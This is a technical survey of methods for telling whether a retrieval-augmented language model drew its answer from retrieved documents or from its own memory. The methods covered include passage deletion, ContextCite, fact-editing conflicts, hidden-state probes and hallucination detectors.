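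Researchers took added triples that were true and did not follow from the graph, hid the object of each, and asked models to fill it in. Untrained models with up to 72 billion parameters succeeded less than 27% of the time. The trained 7-billion-parameter model succeeded only 35.2% of the time, even though it had written the objects itself. A model can thus state a fact in the middle of a chain even if it usually fails to produce that fact when asked directly.

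### Do models notice the gap?

A model might fill gaps because it does not notice them. *IterCOMP* (Yun and Kim, 2026) tested this with 400 MuSiQue questions at each length from two to four hops. Models were given either the answers to all the smaller questions or only the answers up to an intermediate hop, then asked whether this was enough to answer the full question.

| Model | Recognised partial evidence as insufficient | Accepted complete evidence |
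|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 97.8% | 74.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 93.7% | 63.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 88.3% | 83.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.1% | 63.9% |

GPT-4o almost always detected that a later hop was missing, but it also rejected about a quarter of the complete evidence sets, so part of its high score may come from a general tendency to call evidence insufficient. When Yun and Kim asked what further information it needed, its follow-up question was related to the missing hop 90.6% of the time, though GPT-4o itself did the grading.

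Yet the same model answered most of the MuSiQue questions whose contexts Joren and colleagues' autorater had labelled insufficient. The two results are compatible because Yun and Kim gave the model a short list of facts, where a gap is much easier to see than among 20 text snippets. They also asked the model to judge the evidence rather than answer the question, and a model that detects a gap while answering may fill it.

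Keeping a list of open sub-questions helps only partly. *Beyond Retrieval Failure* (2026) describes a search system that records which sub-questions it has resolved and which passages support each one. On MuSiQue, this cut failures caused by missing evidence from 382 to 234, but the system also marked more sub-questions as resolved too early and abstained more often.

Training can reduce unsupported steps more directly. In *FaithRL*, Gui, Li and colleagues (2026) created unanswerable questions by removing exactly one necessary document, and rewarded models for reasoning steps that the evidence supported. In Qwen2.5 7B, the share of supported steps rose from 51.4% to 82.5%. Training that rewarded only the outcome produced no meaningful improvement, since a correct answer earned the same reward however the model reached it. Across three datasets, the model trained with FaithRL gave a correct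 answer or a proper refusal almost as often as with a standard outcome-based method (82.4% against 82.8%), while its rate of wrong answers fell from 14.4% to 7.3%. A supported step may still have come from the model's memory, because the measure checks only whether the evidence supports the step.

Sometimes a model would do better to fill the gap from memory. *PAIRS* (Chen, Qi and colleagues, 2025) describes a question that compares the birth dates of Am Rong and the film director Ava DuVernay. The search found DuVernay's birth year, 1972, but not Am Rong's. Qwen2.5 7B answered incorrectly with these documents, but without them it wrote a background passage with accurate birth dates for both people and correctly answered "Am Rong". It could have read one date and recalled the other, but the incomplete evidence seems to have misled it.

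Partial evidence can suppress a correct memory, but this is a single case, and a question with two possible answers is easy to get right or wrong by chance. On average, retrieval helped slightly, even on questions where the model's memory was consistent. Chen, Qi and colleagues had the model answer each question twice from memory, once directly and once after writing a background passage. The two answers agreed for about a quarter of the questions. On those questions, 50.5% of the answers from memory exactly matched the reference, compared with 53.5% of the answers given with retrieved documents.

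### Auditing a bridged answer

One can investigate a correct answer by splitting the question into single hops and testing each one separately.

1. **Split the question.** MuSiQue comes with such splits, and in these, as *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) explains, a later sub-question can contain a placeholder for an earlier answer. The example becomes "Who starred in *Claudine's Return*?" and "Which role did #1 play in *Married... with Children*?" Replace the placeholder with the correct name, so that a mistake on one hop does not spoil the test of the next.
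2. **Check whether the documents contain each fact.** A person or a second model reads all the retrieved passages and decides whether they answer the sub-question.
3. **Ask each sub-question closed-book.** Use several wordings, since a model may recall a fact under one and not another.
4. **Test for a shortcut.** Remove the film and ask which role an actress played in *Married... with Children*. If the model still answers "Kelly Bundy", it may not have needed the film.

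The second and third steps give four possible results for each hop.

| In the documents? | Known closed-book? | Most likely source |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | The documents |
| No | Yes | Memory |
| Yes | Yes | Either one |
| No | No | A guess, a shortcut, or a memory that the closed-book test missed |

For *Claudine's Return*, one would expect the documents to contain the answer to the first hop, which the model perhaps could not give without them, but not the answer to the second, which the model already knows. That pattern would suggest that the model filled in the missing step from memory.

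The second step must check for the specific fact. Mo and colleagues' prompt gives the example of Trey Parker's birthplace. A passage that names Parker as a creator of *South Park* is about the right person but does not state where he was born, so the verdict is "no". The researchers did not show the judging model the expected answer. Its verdicts matched human ones on 92% of 200 examples, and in most of its mistakes it missed a fact that people considered present.

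Searching the passages for the answer's exact words is a poor substitute for having a model judge whether they support the answer. The word search classified 59.8% of MuSiQue hops as documented, compared with 49.1% for the judging model. For example, a passage could contain the words "Kelly Bundy" without mentioning who played her.

A dataset's own list of supporting passages can wrongly suggest that a fact was in the retrieved documents, or that it was missing. Even when the system had retrieved the listed passage for a hop, the judging model found the fact missing 18.3% of the time. *π-CoT* (2025), which tests a method for answering multi-hop questions, also reports that these lists are incomplete and that useful evidence often came from articles not on them. A hop that looks undocumented may therefore be documented elsewhere in the prompt, so the audit has to cover every retrieved passage.

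The closed-book test is inconclusive for single hops, as it is for whole questions. Ying and colleagues' trained model usually failed to reproduce facts it had supplied itself, and Llama 3 8B failed to complete 1,294 chains even though it could recall every hop in them.

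## Can changing the documents reveal where an answer came from?

A tester can look for the source of an answer without access to the model's internals by changing the prompt and observing how the model responds. The tester can remove all the documents, delete one passage, replace every passage with an irrelevant one, or edit a fact so that the documents contradict the model's memory.

Suppose someone asks what year a company opened its first factory. The search returns five passages about the company, and only one, the key passage, gives the year, 1962.

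| Prompt | Probability that the model answers "1962" (invented) |
|---|---|
| Question only | 0.70 |
| Question and all five passages | 0.95 |
| Question and the four passages without the year | 0.72 |

### Asking without documents

The closed-book probability of 0.70 shows that the model can usually produce the year without the documents, but not that it answered from memory when it had the key passage.

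*Cited but Unused* shows only a weak connection between whether a model can state a fact without documents and whether it takes that fact from memory when it has them. Without documents, the six models could state 33% to 84% of the facts they later took from memory and 10% to 60% of the facts they later took from the documents. The share was higher for facts from memory in every model, but the two ranges overlap widely.

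The result also depends on whether the model may decline to answer. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) describes a test in which six leading models had to guess even when uncertain. This reveals knowledge that would be missed if a model abstained, but it also produces more lucky answers. The researchers therefore separated correct answers to yes/no questions and to choices between two named options from the rest, which they counted as memorised. The last group can still include educated guesses, like those about new *Minecraft* features.

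### Deleting one passage

Deleting a single passage and measuring the effect is called *leave-one-out*. The model does not have to write a new answer. Instead, one calculates how probable the original answer would have been without the passage. For an answer R, a question Q, a context C and a passage s, the usual measure is the drop in log-probability:

drop(s) = log p(R | C, Q) − log p(R | C without s, Q)

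Logarithms are convenient because an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and a logarithm turns that product into a sum. A drop of zero means deleting the passage did not change the answer's probability, and a negative drop means the passage had made the answer less likely.

In the factory example, the drop for the key passage is ln 0.95 − ln 0.72 ≈ 0.28, so the passage made the answer 1.32 times as likely. A different model that never learned the year might give it with a probability of only 0.03 when the key passage is missing. Its drop would be ln 0.95 − ln 0.03 ≈ 3.46, about 12 times as large for the same passage and answer. In *ContextCite*, Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) counted a sentence as relevant only if deleting it changed the answer's probability by a factor of at least two. By that standard, the key passage is relevant for the second model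 but not for the first.

A large drop is good evidence that the model relied on the deleted text, as long as the deletion did not damage the remaining text. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Deleting the middle sentence changes "he" from Charlie to John. A large drop is not evidence that the deleted text supports the answer, since a model can depend on a list of actresses that does not contain the answer.

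### When memory and document agree

A small drop is harder to interpret because the model may already know what the passage states, as with the pandas documentation. The answer is then *overdetermined*, meaning that either the passage or the model's memory would have been enough to produce it.

If the factory question is asked 100 times, the model answers correctly 95 times with all the passages and 72 times without the key passage. Assuming the passage never turns a correct answer into a wrong one, 23 of the 95 correct answers needed it, and the other 72 would have been correct either way. The probabilities in the table would be the same whether the model read the year in all 72 of those cases or recalled it in all of them. The passage could therefore have produced anywhere from 24% to 100% of the correct answers. Deletion shows only the lower figure. It would also be a mistake to conclude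 from the closed-book result of 0.70 that most of the correct answers came from memory.

One can still compare the key passage with the others. Trinh and colleagues divide the accuracy lost by removing the most important passages by the accuracy gained from the whole context. In the example, this gives (0.95 − 0.72) / (0.95 − 0.70) = 92%. The key passage thus accounts for nearly all of the improvement from the documents, though that improvement was only 25 points.

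Overdetermination also occurs when several passages state the same fact, but a tester can delete all the copies together. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) does this with long visual documents by masking first the region marked as evidence and then every region that states the fact. If a correct answer survives the first mask but not the second, it depended on the fact being in the document, which deleting only the marked region would not have shown. Such copies are common in the dataset MMDocRAG, where 24% of the lists of candidate quotes contained both a marked and an unmarked quote for the same fact. An answer that the model also remembers can survive both masks, because masking the document does not remove the model's memory.

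Trinh and colleagues tested the effect of memory by training three open models on cybersecurity documents and comparing attribution scores before and after. Scores from three of the four attribution methods fell after training. Scores from the fourth, which uses the model's internal states rather than the probability of its answer, changed only slightly.

They then tried to use low scores as a sign of memory. Each test context combined three passages from the training documents with three from documents left out of that training, and the methods had to identify which were which. The best accuracy was 52%, against 50% for chance. The labels show what the model had trained on rather than what it used for a particular answer, so this result alone does not prove that the scores are useless for detecting what it used.

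*Cited but Unused* provides a closer test because it labels claims by whether the model followed an edited passage. A method's score is the chance that it ranks a random claim from memory as more memory-like than a random claim from the documents, so guessing would score 0.5. Leave-one-out scored between 0.54 and 0.67 across the six models. A finer comparison, which measures how much the documents change the model's predictions at the exact word in dispute, averaged 0.79. On Qwen2.5-7B, however, its score fell from 0.78 to 0.65 when the test included only facts the model already knew. The finer comparison therefore mainly detects whether the model knows a fact, and it is weakest where either memory or the documents could have produced the answer.

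### Learning from many random deletions

Leave-one-out requires a separate run of the model for every passage or sentence. ContextCite, the method that Cohen-Wang and colleagues introduced in 2024, needs fewer runs because it deletes many sentences at once:

1. Split the context into *sources*, usually sentences.
2. Keep each source with probability one-half, delete the rest, and calculate the probability of the original answer. Repeat this with new random selections, typically 32 times.
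3. Convert each probability p to log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), which can take any value and therefore suit a linear model better.
4. Fit the model log-odds ≈ b + w₁v₁ + … + w_d v_d, where vᵢ is 1 if source i was present and 0 if not. The fitting method, LASSO, pushes most of the weights to zero.

Each weight wᵢ is the attribution score for one source. In one example, 32 deletions were enough for a context of 98 sentences, because only two of the sentences had much influence on the answer. The number of deletions required grows in proportion to the number of influential sources, but only with the logarithm of the total number of sources.

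Random deletion also handles repeated information better than leave-one-out. Suppose two passages state a fact that is not in the model's memory, and either is enough for a correct answer. Leave-one-out gives both a score of zero. With random deletion, each passage makes a difference when the other is absent, which is half the time, so a simple linear fit gives each passage half of the full effect. With *m* copies, each passage's share falls to 1/2ᵐ⁻¹, or one-sixteenth for five copies. Cohen-Wang and colleagues warn that the linear model may fail when many sources contain the same information.

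Randomly deleting parts of the prompt does not remove a fact the model remembers well, so the score for the passage stays near zero however many deletions one tries. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggested that if a model used its memory, the method would attribute the answer to no source. But the result could be the same if the model had read the passage and also knew the fact. Low scores throughout therefore show only that the answer did not need the documents, and the model may still have used them.

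Most later work reduces the computation that the deletions require. *AttriBoT* (2024) approximates leave-one-out, partly by using a smaller model to discard unimportant sources first. *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (Pan, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) uses the results of earlier deletions to choose each new one, and needs up to 30% fewer model runs than existing methods.

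The method in *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) does most of its computation in advance. It uses about 64,000 runs with random deletions to learn which of a model's attention weights, the numbers that determine how much the model draws on each earlier token, predict the effect of a deletion. Scoring a new answer then takes less than half the time of a single run. The method performs about as well as ContextCite does with many deletions, but it needs access to the model's internals.

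Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, estimate the effect of deleting each token. The number of runs their algorithm needs depends on the desired accuracy, not on the length of the prompt. Their guarantee assumes that the output changes smoothly enough as one gradually suppresses tokens. Measurements on a small model, Llama 3.2 1B, were consistent with this assumption.

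If a model writes "He was born in 1990" and then "He is 34 years old", ContextCite can miss the source of the age because it follows from the model's own previous sentence. Another successor, *Tokengeist* (2026), addresses such chains in conversations with agents by tracing a statement to earlier text, then tracing that text to its own source. Adding this step to ContextCite improved every measure for all four models tested.

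*Jevidence* (2026) describes a method that learns from leave-one-out scores but finds the evidence marked by people more often than leave-one-out does. The advantage extends to questions where the evidence has copies and to questions the model can answer without the document. This makes the method useful for showing readers where to check an answer. But if the model did not need the document, finding the marked evidence shows only that the document supports the answer, not that the model relied on it.

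### Replacing every passage with an irrelevant one

A closed-book prompt contains no passages and often has different instructions, so it differs from a normal prompt in more than the missing evidence. A tester can instead replace each passage with one of similar length that lacks the answer, and keep the instructions and the number of passages the same. If the model still answers correctly, it can do so without the original evidence when the prompt is otherwise like a normal one.

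However, a model that declines to answer may still know the answer. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, gave three small models five passages that a search had ranked highly but did not contain the answer. When instructed to abstain if the context was insufficient, the models answered at most 3% of the questions. This figure measures how well they followed the instruction, and they could remember far more answers. Testers should permit a model to use its memory if they want to know what it remembers, and keep the product's own instructions if they want to know how a finished product behaves.

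Replacement passages on the same topic can supply a name that helps the model recall the answer, as the cast list does for *Claudine's Return*, or mislead it. Unrelated passages help less, so comparing the two kinds shows what the topic alone contributes. Neither comparison resolves overdetermination. In *Cited but Unused*, the effect of removing the whole context detected answers from memory only moderately well, with scores between 0.62 and 0.75.

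### Editing a fact

If the documents and the model's memory give different answers, the answer itself indicates which one the model followed. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, automated this test. They selected questions whose answers were names, dates, numbers or places, and replaced every mention of the answer in the passage with another of the same type. One edited passage, for example, says that the United States declared war on Taiwan in 1917, instead of Germany. They used only questions that the model had answered correctly before the edit and calculated a *memorization ratio*:

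M = p_o / (p_o + p_s)

Here p_o is the share of responses that give the original answer, and p_s is the share that give the substitute. The team trained versions of T5, an older language model, to answer questions. These models still gave the original answer in up to 20% of cases after training on one dataset and up to 75% after training on another, most often for questions that resembled their training examples.

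Later work found much lower rates. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) used many passages per question and found that 2% to 15% of answers still came from memory when every passage had been edited. Other researchers objected that swapping names produces incoherent text and found that models follow false evidence more readily when it looks realistic.

Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024), in *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents*, used real documents instead of false ones. They asked models questions without any documents and kept those where the model's answer was wrong and contradicted a real passage. For example, one model answered that Nikola Tesla contracted malaria in 1873, but the disease in the passage was cholera. When given the passages, the three main models kept their wrong answers in only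 0.1% to 6.2% of cases. They did so more often when the wrong answer also appeared somewhere in the passage. The low rates may partly reflect the choice of questions, since a passage probably overrides a wrong answer more easily than a well-known true one.

An incomplete edit can also make a model seem to answer from memory when it doesn't. *Cited but Unused* at first changed the text of passages but not their titles, so a passage headed "2016 Summer Olympics" could give the year as 2029. A model that answered "2016" might have read it in the title. Editing the titles too roughly halved the measured rates, to between 1.2% and 15.7%. Between 19% and 24% of the records still gave neither the original nor the edited value and had to be discarded.

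The memorization ratio also ignores such answers. When Setiawan edited passages to support a wrong answer, 63% of the models' answers repeated the planted error and 3% were correct. The ratio is 3 / (3 + 63), or about 5%, which leaves out the remaining third of answers that matched neither. Setiawan also did not restrict the test to facts the models knew, so in many cases the models may have had no correct answer in memory.

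### Why a conflict is a different situation

Even a perfect edit changes the situation it is meant to explain, because the document and the model's memory agreed before the edit and conflict after it. This conflict may cause a model that had been answering from memory to switch to the document, or a model that had been using the document to reject the edited passage.

The size of the edit can affect how often a model gives the original answer. In *Cited but Unused*, Qwen2.5-7B gave the original year in 4.6% of cases when the edit moved it by 2 to 5 years, 8.2% when the edit moved it by 18 to 40 years, and 16.3% when the edit moved it by 120 to 200 years. The choice of false year can't change where the unedited answers came from, so at least part of the rate must reflect how believable the edit is. In about a quarter of the records, the larger Qwen2.5-14B reported the year in the passage,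 gave the year from its own memory, and said that the source seemed wrong.

Newer models are sensitive to plausibility too. On tasks in *Task Matters* (2025) that required following the context, GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower when the context made an implausible claim that contradicted its memory than when there was no conflict. Instructions also affect the outcome. As *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) points out, a model should follow a false document about a film's director if the prompt begins "Based on this document", but not if it begins "Based on your own knowledge".

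Edits can also make a document harder to reason about. In *MemoReason*, accuracy fell as researchers replaced up to half of the real names in a document with fictitious ones, then partly recovered as they replaced the rest. A half-edited document contains both unfamiliar names and claims that contradict what the model knows about the familiar ones, and either could cause a wrong answer. Fully fictitious documents avoid these contradictions, but the model has no memory of their subjects, so they can't be used to measure memory's influence.

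In the factory example, suppose the tester changes 1962 to 1990 and the model answers "1990" in 90 of 100 runs. The model then usually follows the passage when it conflicts with the model's memory. This makes it more plausible that the model also used the passage when the two agreed, but it does not establish how the model produced the 72 answers that would have been correct either way. Brink and colleagues studied such cases with a classifier that examines the model's internal states. When memory and context were each enough to answer the question, the classifier attributed 87.1% of the answers to the context.

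### Choosing a test

| Question | Test | How to read the result |
|---|---|---|
| Could the model answer without documents? | Ask closed-book in several wordings. | A correct answer shows that memory or a guess was available, not that the model used it with documents. |
| Did the answer need this passage? | Delete the passage. | A large drop suggests that it did. After a small drop, the model may still have read it. |
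| Did copies hide the passage's effect? | Delete every passage that states the fact. | If the drop becomes large, copies were responsible. If it stays small, memory or a guess could replace them. |
| Which sentences in a long context mattered most? | Fit a linear model to random deletions. | High scores identify influential sentences. Low scores do not rule out that the model read them. |
| Does the system answer when its search fails? | Replace all passages with irrelevant ones and keep the instructions. | The result describes the system under those instructions. An abstention does not show that the model lacks the fact. |
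| Which source prevails when they disagree? | Edit the fact everywhere, including titles, and vary the size of the edit. | The result applies to conflicts of that kind, not necessarily to cases of agreement. |
| Which source produced the answer when both contain it? | None of these tests, alone or combined. | Deletion gives a minimum for the passage's role, and the rest remains undetermined. |

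## Can a model's internal states show whether it read or recalled an answer?

Even where changing the documents cannot show whether a model read or recalled its answer, the computation inside the model may differ.

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers (4,096 of them in Llama 3.1 8B) and revises the list in every layer. Researchers call the list at one token and one layer a *hidden state*. A *probe* is a small classifier that predicts some property from hidden states, in this case whether the model read its answer or recalled it. A *linear probe* only multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results, so it can succeed only if the hidden state already contains the information in a simple form. Its success does not show that the model uses that information.

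### Making examples with a known source

Training such a probe requires answers whose source is certain. Brink and colleagues built the *AttriWiki* dataset for this purpose. Each example is meant to leave the model only one source for its answer. They sampled 20,000 Wikipedia pages and prepared separate examples for Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B.

1. GPT-4o mini picks up to three names from a passage, leaving out numbers and dates. One passage, about the Battle of Evesham in 1265, mentions King Henry III.
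2. The target model gets three chances to produce the name without seeing it: in a dialogue, in answer to a question, and as the continuation of the passage. A single success makes the name "known".
3. If the name is known, GPT-4o mini removes every mention of it, so the model has to recall it. If the name is unknown, it stays in the passage for the model to read. GPT-4o mini then removes some other name, so that missing text does not give away the category.
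4. GPT-4o mini adds an unfinished sentence such as "The [description] is called ...", and the target model completes it.
5. The team records the hidden states at the first token the model generates and at the last token of the name.

The second step is lenient because Brink and colleagues preferred losing an example to including one where the model could have used both sources. This left between 24,336 and 27,244 examples per model.

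### The probes and their scores

The simplest probe uses only the last layer:

p = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the hidden state, w contains one weight for each of its numbers, and b is a constant. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns the sum w·h + b into a probability that the model recalled the answer. A sum of 0 gives 0.5, and a sum of 2 gives 0.88.

A second version also learns which of the L layers to use. It blends their hidden states and applies the same formula to the result:

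h̄ = α₁h₁ + α₂h₂ + … + α_L h_L

p = σ(w · h̄ + b)

The layer weights α are positive and add up to 1. A third version replaces the linear formula with a small neural network.

The table gives each probe's *macro-F1* on pages that were not in its training data. The F1 score for a category combines how often the probe is right when it picks that category with the share of that category's cases it finds. Macro-F1 is the average of the two categories' F1 scores. A perfect probe scores 1, and random guessing scores about 0.5.

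| Model | Token | Last layer | Weighted layers | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | First generated | 0.841 | 0.919 | 0.922 |
| Mistral 7B | First generated | 0.844 | 0.922 | 0.933 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | First generated | 0.835 | 0.912 | 0.926 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | End of name | 0.854 | 0.948 | 0.955 |
| Mistral 7B | End of name | 0.904 | 0.958 | 0.961 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | End of name | 0.867 | 0.935 | 0.949 |

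The weighted probe relied mostly on the middle and upper-middle layers. Probing the end of the name gives better scores, but Brink and colleagues used the first generated token in later tests because it also works when the model answers incorrectly.

The choice of names could explain part of the probes' success. Known and unknown names differ in kind, and so do their passages. Passages with known names more often contained words such as "countries" and "nationalities", while those with unknown names more often contained "towns" and "born in". Classifiers given only the text scored 0.65 to 0.67. The probes did much better, but hidden states may also encode how familiar a name is to the model, which is information no text classifier has.

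### What does the probe detect?

In AttriWiki, recalled names are always familiar to the model and never appear in the passage, while read names are always unfamiliar and appear in it. A probe could therefore score well by detecting whether a name is familiar or appears in the passage, instead of whether the model recalled or read it.

The weighted probe was also right for 92% to 99.6% of answers on SQuAD, where the passages contain the answers, and for 95.5% to 99.6% on WebQuestions, which has no passages. These results don't show whether the probe detects reading or only the presence of a passage, because labeling an answer as read whenever the prompt contained a passage, and as recalled otherwise, would have scored 100% on both sets.

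When known facts were paired with unrelated passages, the probe still classified 92% of the answers as recalled, so it detects more than the presence of a passage. When an answer was available from both memory and the passage, the probe attributed it to the passage 87.1% of the time, so it also detects more than whether a fact is familiar to the model.

The possibility that the probes merely detect the answer's presence in the passage is harder to rule out. In one test, unrelated passages contained the correct answer word for word. The weighted probe's accuracy for Llama fell to 72.4%, and the neural network's fell to 54.1%, close to chance. The answer's words alone can therefore mislead a probe. However, the team did not check that the passages were irrelevant, so the model may sometimes have taken the answer from them.

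Conflicts between memory and the passage are a better test, because the passage always contains an answer and only the model's choice between the two varies. The weighted probe reached a macro-F1 of 0.77 to 0.81 on conflicts, although it was not trained on any. An earlier probe that was trained on conflicts reached 0.64 to 0.76. The results varied by subject, and for Mistral the score was only 0.37 on corporate facts, which AttriWiki hardly covers.

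A probe could pass even this test by detecting only whether the model's answer matches the passage, since planted answers match it and remembered ones don't. When memory and the passage agree, the answer always matches, so such a probe would label it as read even if the model had recalled it. None of the tests excludes this possibility, because nobody knows the true source of the answers behind the 87.1%. The probe's labels for these answers are therefore extrapolated from cases where memory and the passage differ.

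The same problem affects answers that need both sources, as in the *Claudine's Return* example. The probe assigns one label to the whole answer, and its training data included no mixed cases. At the first token of "Kelly Bundy", it might well classify the answer as recalled, although the model could not have answered without the cast list. Brink and colleagues describe their target as the "dominant" source and suggest extending the method to longer sequences.

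### Changing the internal states

A probe only finds a correlation, so Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *Context or Knowledge*, tested for a causal role by changing the internal states. They gave four models with 7 to 32 billion parameters a document and a simple factual question, then asked each model whether its answer came from the document or its own knowledge. When asked for the capital of France, the models answered "Paris" and named the document as the source if it stated the answer, or their own knowledge if the document was irrelevant.

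The team changed the stored states after the model had answered but before asking about the source. Deleting or replacing the document's states never changed what the model said about its source. Replacing the states of the question and answer with those from a run with a different document changed it every time, even though the words were the same. The models therefore named their source using information left over from answering, without rereading the document. The team could also change which source a model used by altering similar states while it answered.

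This strengthens the case that hidden states carry information about the answer's source, but the two kinds of run differ in whether the document contains the answer and perhaps also in whether the model used it. Afendulev and colleagues say their results cannot separate these two differences. They also kept only runs in which the model first gave the expected reply, so the experiment does not measure how often such replies are true.

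A third approach compares a model's hidden states with and without a document. In *The Attribution Blind Spot*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) used the difference to tell whether the document had probably been in the model's training data. Their AUC, the same kind of ranking score as in *Cited but Unused*, was 0.71 to 0.95 across nine models. Guessing gives 0.5, and methods based on the probability of the document's text scored 0.55 to 0.60.

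A model can still read a document that it saw in training, so this is evidence only that the model could have recalled the answer. Yu and colleagues state that their method cannot establish the source of any single answer. On another dataset, the AUC was 0.48 to 0.55, where 0.5 is chance. They attribute this to the different origins of the dataset's two groups of documents, but such a difference would normally make the groups easier to tell apart. In their main dataset, the documents from the training data date from before March 2017 and the others from after February 2018, so the method may partly have detected newer material. Matching the two groups by topic lowered the AUC by at most 0.06 in the three models tested, which is evidence that the method did not rely mainly on broad differences in subject, but it could still have relied on date.

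### Does using the wrong source lead to errors?

Brink and colleagues also used their probe to study mistakes. They gave the models SQuAD questions with an irrelevant passage when the answer was in the model's memory, and with the right passage when it was not. They then compared error rates when the probe indicated the appropriate source with error rates when it did not.

When the model needed its memory but seemed to rely on the irrelevant passage, errors rose by up to about 70%, a relative increase that would take an error rate of 20% to 34%. When the model needed the passage but seemed to rely on memory, errors rose by about 30%.

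The smaller figure is puzzling because a model that ignores the passage and has no memory of the answer should almost always be wrong. Unless errors were already very common, some of these answers probably came from the passage, or the closed-book test missed facts that the model knew. The link with errors also does not show that using the wrong source caused them, since a confusing question could both mislead the model and produce an unusual hidden state. The probe cannot detect errors in general, because a model can use the right source and still be wrong.

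### Attention for reading, feed-forward layers for recall?

Each layer of a language model has two main parts. *Attention* moves information between tokens, and a passage can influence the answer only through it. The *feed-forward network* then processes each token separately, and earlier research found that it stores many facts. Attention to the documents may therefore suggest reading, and strong feed-forward activity may suggest recall, but neither is conclusive.

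Brink and colleagues summarise 2025 work by Zhao and others, which found that facts from memory and facts from the context travel through largely different attention circuits, so attention takes part in recall as well as reading. The two signals also persist side by side instead of one suppressing the other, which is encouraging for measuring both. However, that work studied conflicts between memory and context, and the signals may behave differently when the two agree.

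Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024), in *ReDeEP*, turned the simple division into two scores. For each token of a response, they take the 10% of context tokens that an attention head weights most heavily and average their final hidden states. The *external context score* is the similarity between this average, e, and the new token's own final state, x:

external context score = cos(e, x)

For the *parametric knowledge score*, they convert the hidden state into a set of next-token probabilities, q, before and after a feed-forward network. They then measure how much the network changed them, using a standard distance between probability distributions called the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD):

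parametric knowledge score = JSD(q_before, q_after)

ReDeEP adds up the parametric scores of selected layers and subtracts the context scores of selected attention heads. It treats a high result as a sign of *hallucination*, here meaning a statement that the documents contradict or do not support. On RAGTruth, a set of responses in which people marked hallucinations, the better of ReDeEP's two versions reached an AUC of 0.75 for Llama 2 7B and 0.82 for Llama 2 13B.

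Scores that detect hallucinations do not necessarily detect recall. The context score can be high for a recalled answer if that answer resembles the passage. A feed-forward network can also change a prediction without adding a stored fact. Sun and colleagues found lower parametric scores when the model knew the true answer than when it did not know it and hallucinated. The documents were accurate in these cases, so the model may have read the answers it knew instead of recalling them. Even so, a high parametric score is not a reliable sign that the model recalled a fact correctly.

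Yeh, Li and Mallick (2025), in *LUMINA*, object that Sun and colleagues never checked whether their scores measure the use of each source. They propose one score for how much the predictions change when random documents replace the retrieved ones, and another for how late in the layers the final prediction emerges. As expected, the first score was higher with documents than without them, and the second was higher without them. But these results are averages over more than 65,000 tokens, so they are weak evidence about any single answer. Like other replacement tests, the first score is also less reliable when the model already knows the fact.

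### Failed replications and opposite signs

ReDeEP's results held up poorly outside its original tests. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) shows that RAGTruth combines three tasks with very different hallucination rates. For Llama 2 7B, people marked hallucinations in 86% of the descriptions written from structured data, compared with 52% of the answers to questions and 46% of the summaries. A rule that flagged every description and nothing else scored an AUC of 0.71, nearly matching ReDeEP.

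Within the separate tasks, the token-by-token version of ReDeEP scored 0.40, 0.64 and 0.58. With Llama 3 8B and settings chosen on RAGTruth, it scored 0.50 on a second dataset, the same as guessing. Linear probes for hallucination trained on RAGTruth did little better on SQuAD, scoring about 0.51. Dubanowska and colleagues recommend comparing every detector with simple rules, testing it on new datasets, and looking for something narrower than hallucination, such as the switch between context and memory. AttriWiki follows much of this advice, although a simple rule could easily have passed its own transfer test.

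A study of citations found nearly the opposite pattern in the feed-forward layers. Dassen, Kotula and colleagues (2026), in *FACTUM*, had two Llama models write reports from up to 15 documents and examined the hidden states at each citation number. They measured the size of the change v that each feed-forward network made to the hidden state:

parametric force = ‖v‖ = √(v₁² + v₂² + … + v_d²)

Correct citations had *higher* parametric force than incorrect ones. Dassen and colleagues suggest that the model's memory was confirming what the document stated. On the 8B model, their full set of scores reached an AUC of 0.74, while their version of ReDeEP's scores reached 0.54 to 0.61, depending on the classifier.

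The two findings do not strictly contradict each other, because ReDeEP measures the change in predicted words across a whole response, while FACTUM measures the size of an internal change at a single citation number. Still, strong feed-forward activity cannot be treated as a sign of an unsupported answer if it accompanies correct citations. The pattern also changed with model size. For correct citations, the attention and feed-forward changes pointed in more similar directions in the 3B model, but in less similar directions in the 8B model, according to its best detector.

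### Two explanations of a remembered fact

Even if an answer certainly came from memory, researchers may disagree about where in memory it came from. They can look for the training examples that most influenced the answer (*instance attribution*) or for the individual units in the network that contributed most to it (*neuron attribution*). Augenstein (2026), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, describes how her research group compared the two methods. The group matched influential examples with important neurons and tested whether activating or suppressing those neurons affected the model's predictions.

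The two methods gave different explanations of the same predictions. The group could remove most of the feed-forward neurons it studied without changing the predictions much, which contradicts the view that these neurons hold most of the model's knowledge. Augenstein suggests that the attention weights may store some of it. Further training on the examples that instance attribution selected worked no better than training on the same number of random ones, probably because the selected examples were less varied.

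Both methods examine only what a model learned in training, so neither shows whether it read or recalled an answer. But their conflicting results weaken the case for any method that equates recall with activity in one part of the network. Augenstein also warns that applying attribution to only some of a model's parameters, as researchers often do to save computation, can give contradictory results.

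### Larger and closed models

The AttriWiki probes cover models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and none of the experiments above used a model larger than 32 billion. Larger models know more, so more of their answers will be overdetermined, and the probes have been tested least on such answers. The change that Dassen and colleagues found between 3 and 8 billion parameters also suggests that the same internal pattern may not hold in a much larger model.

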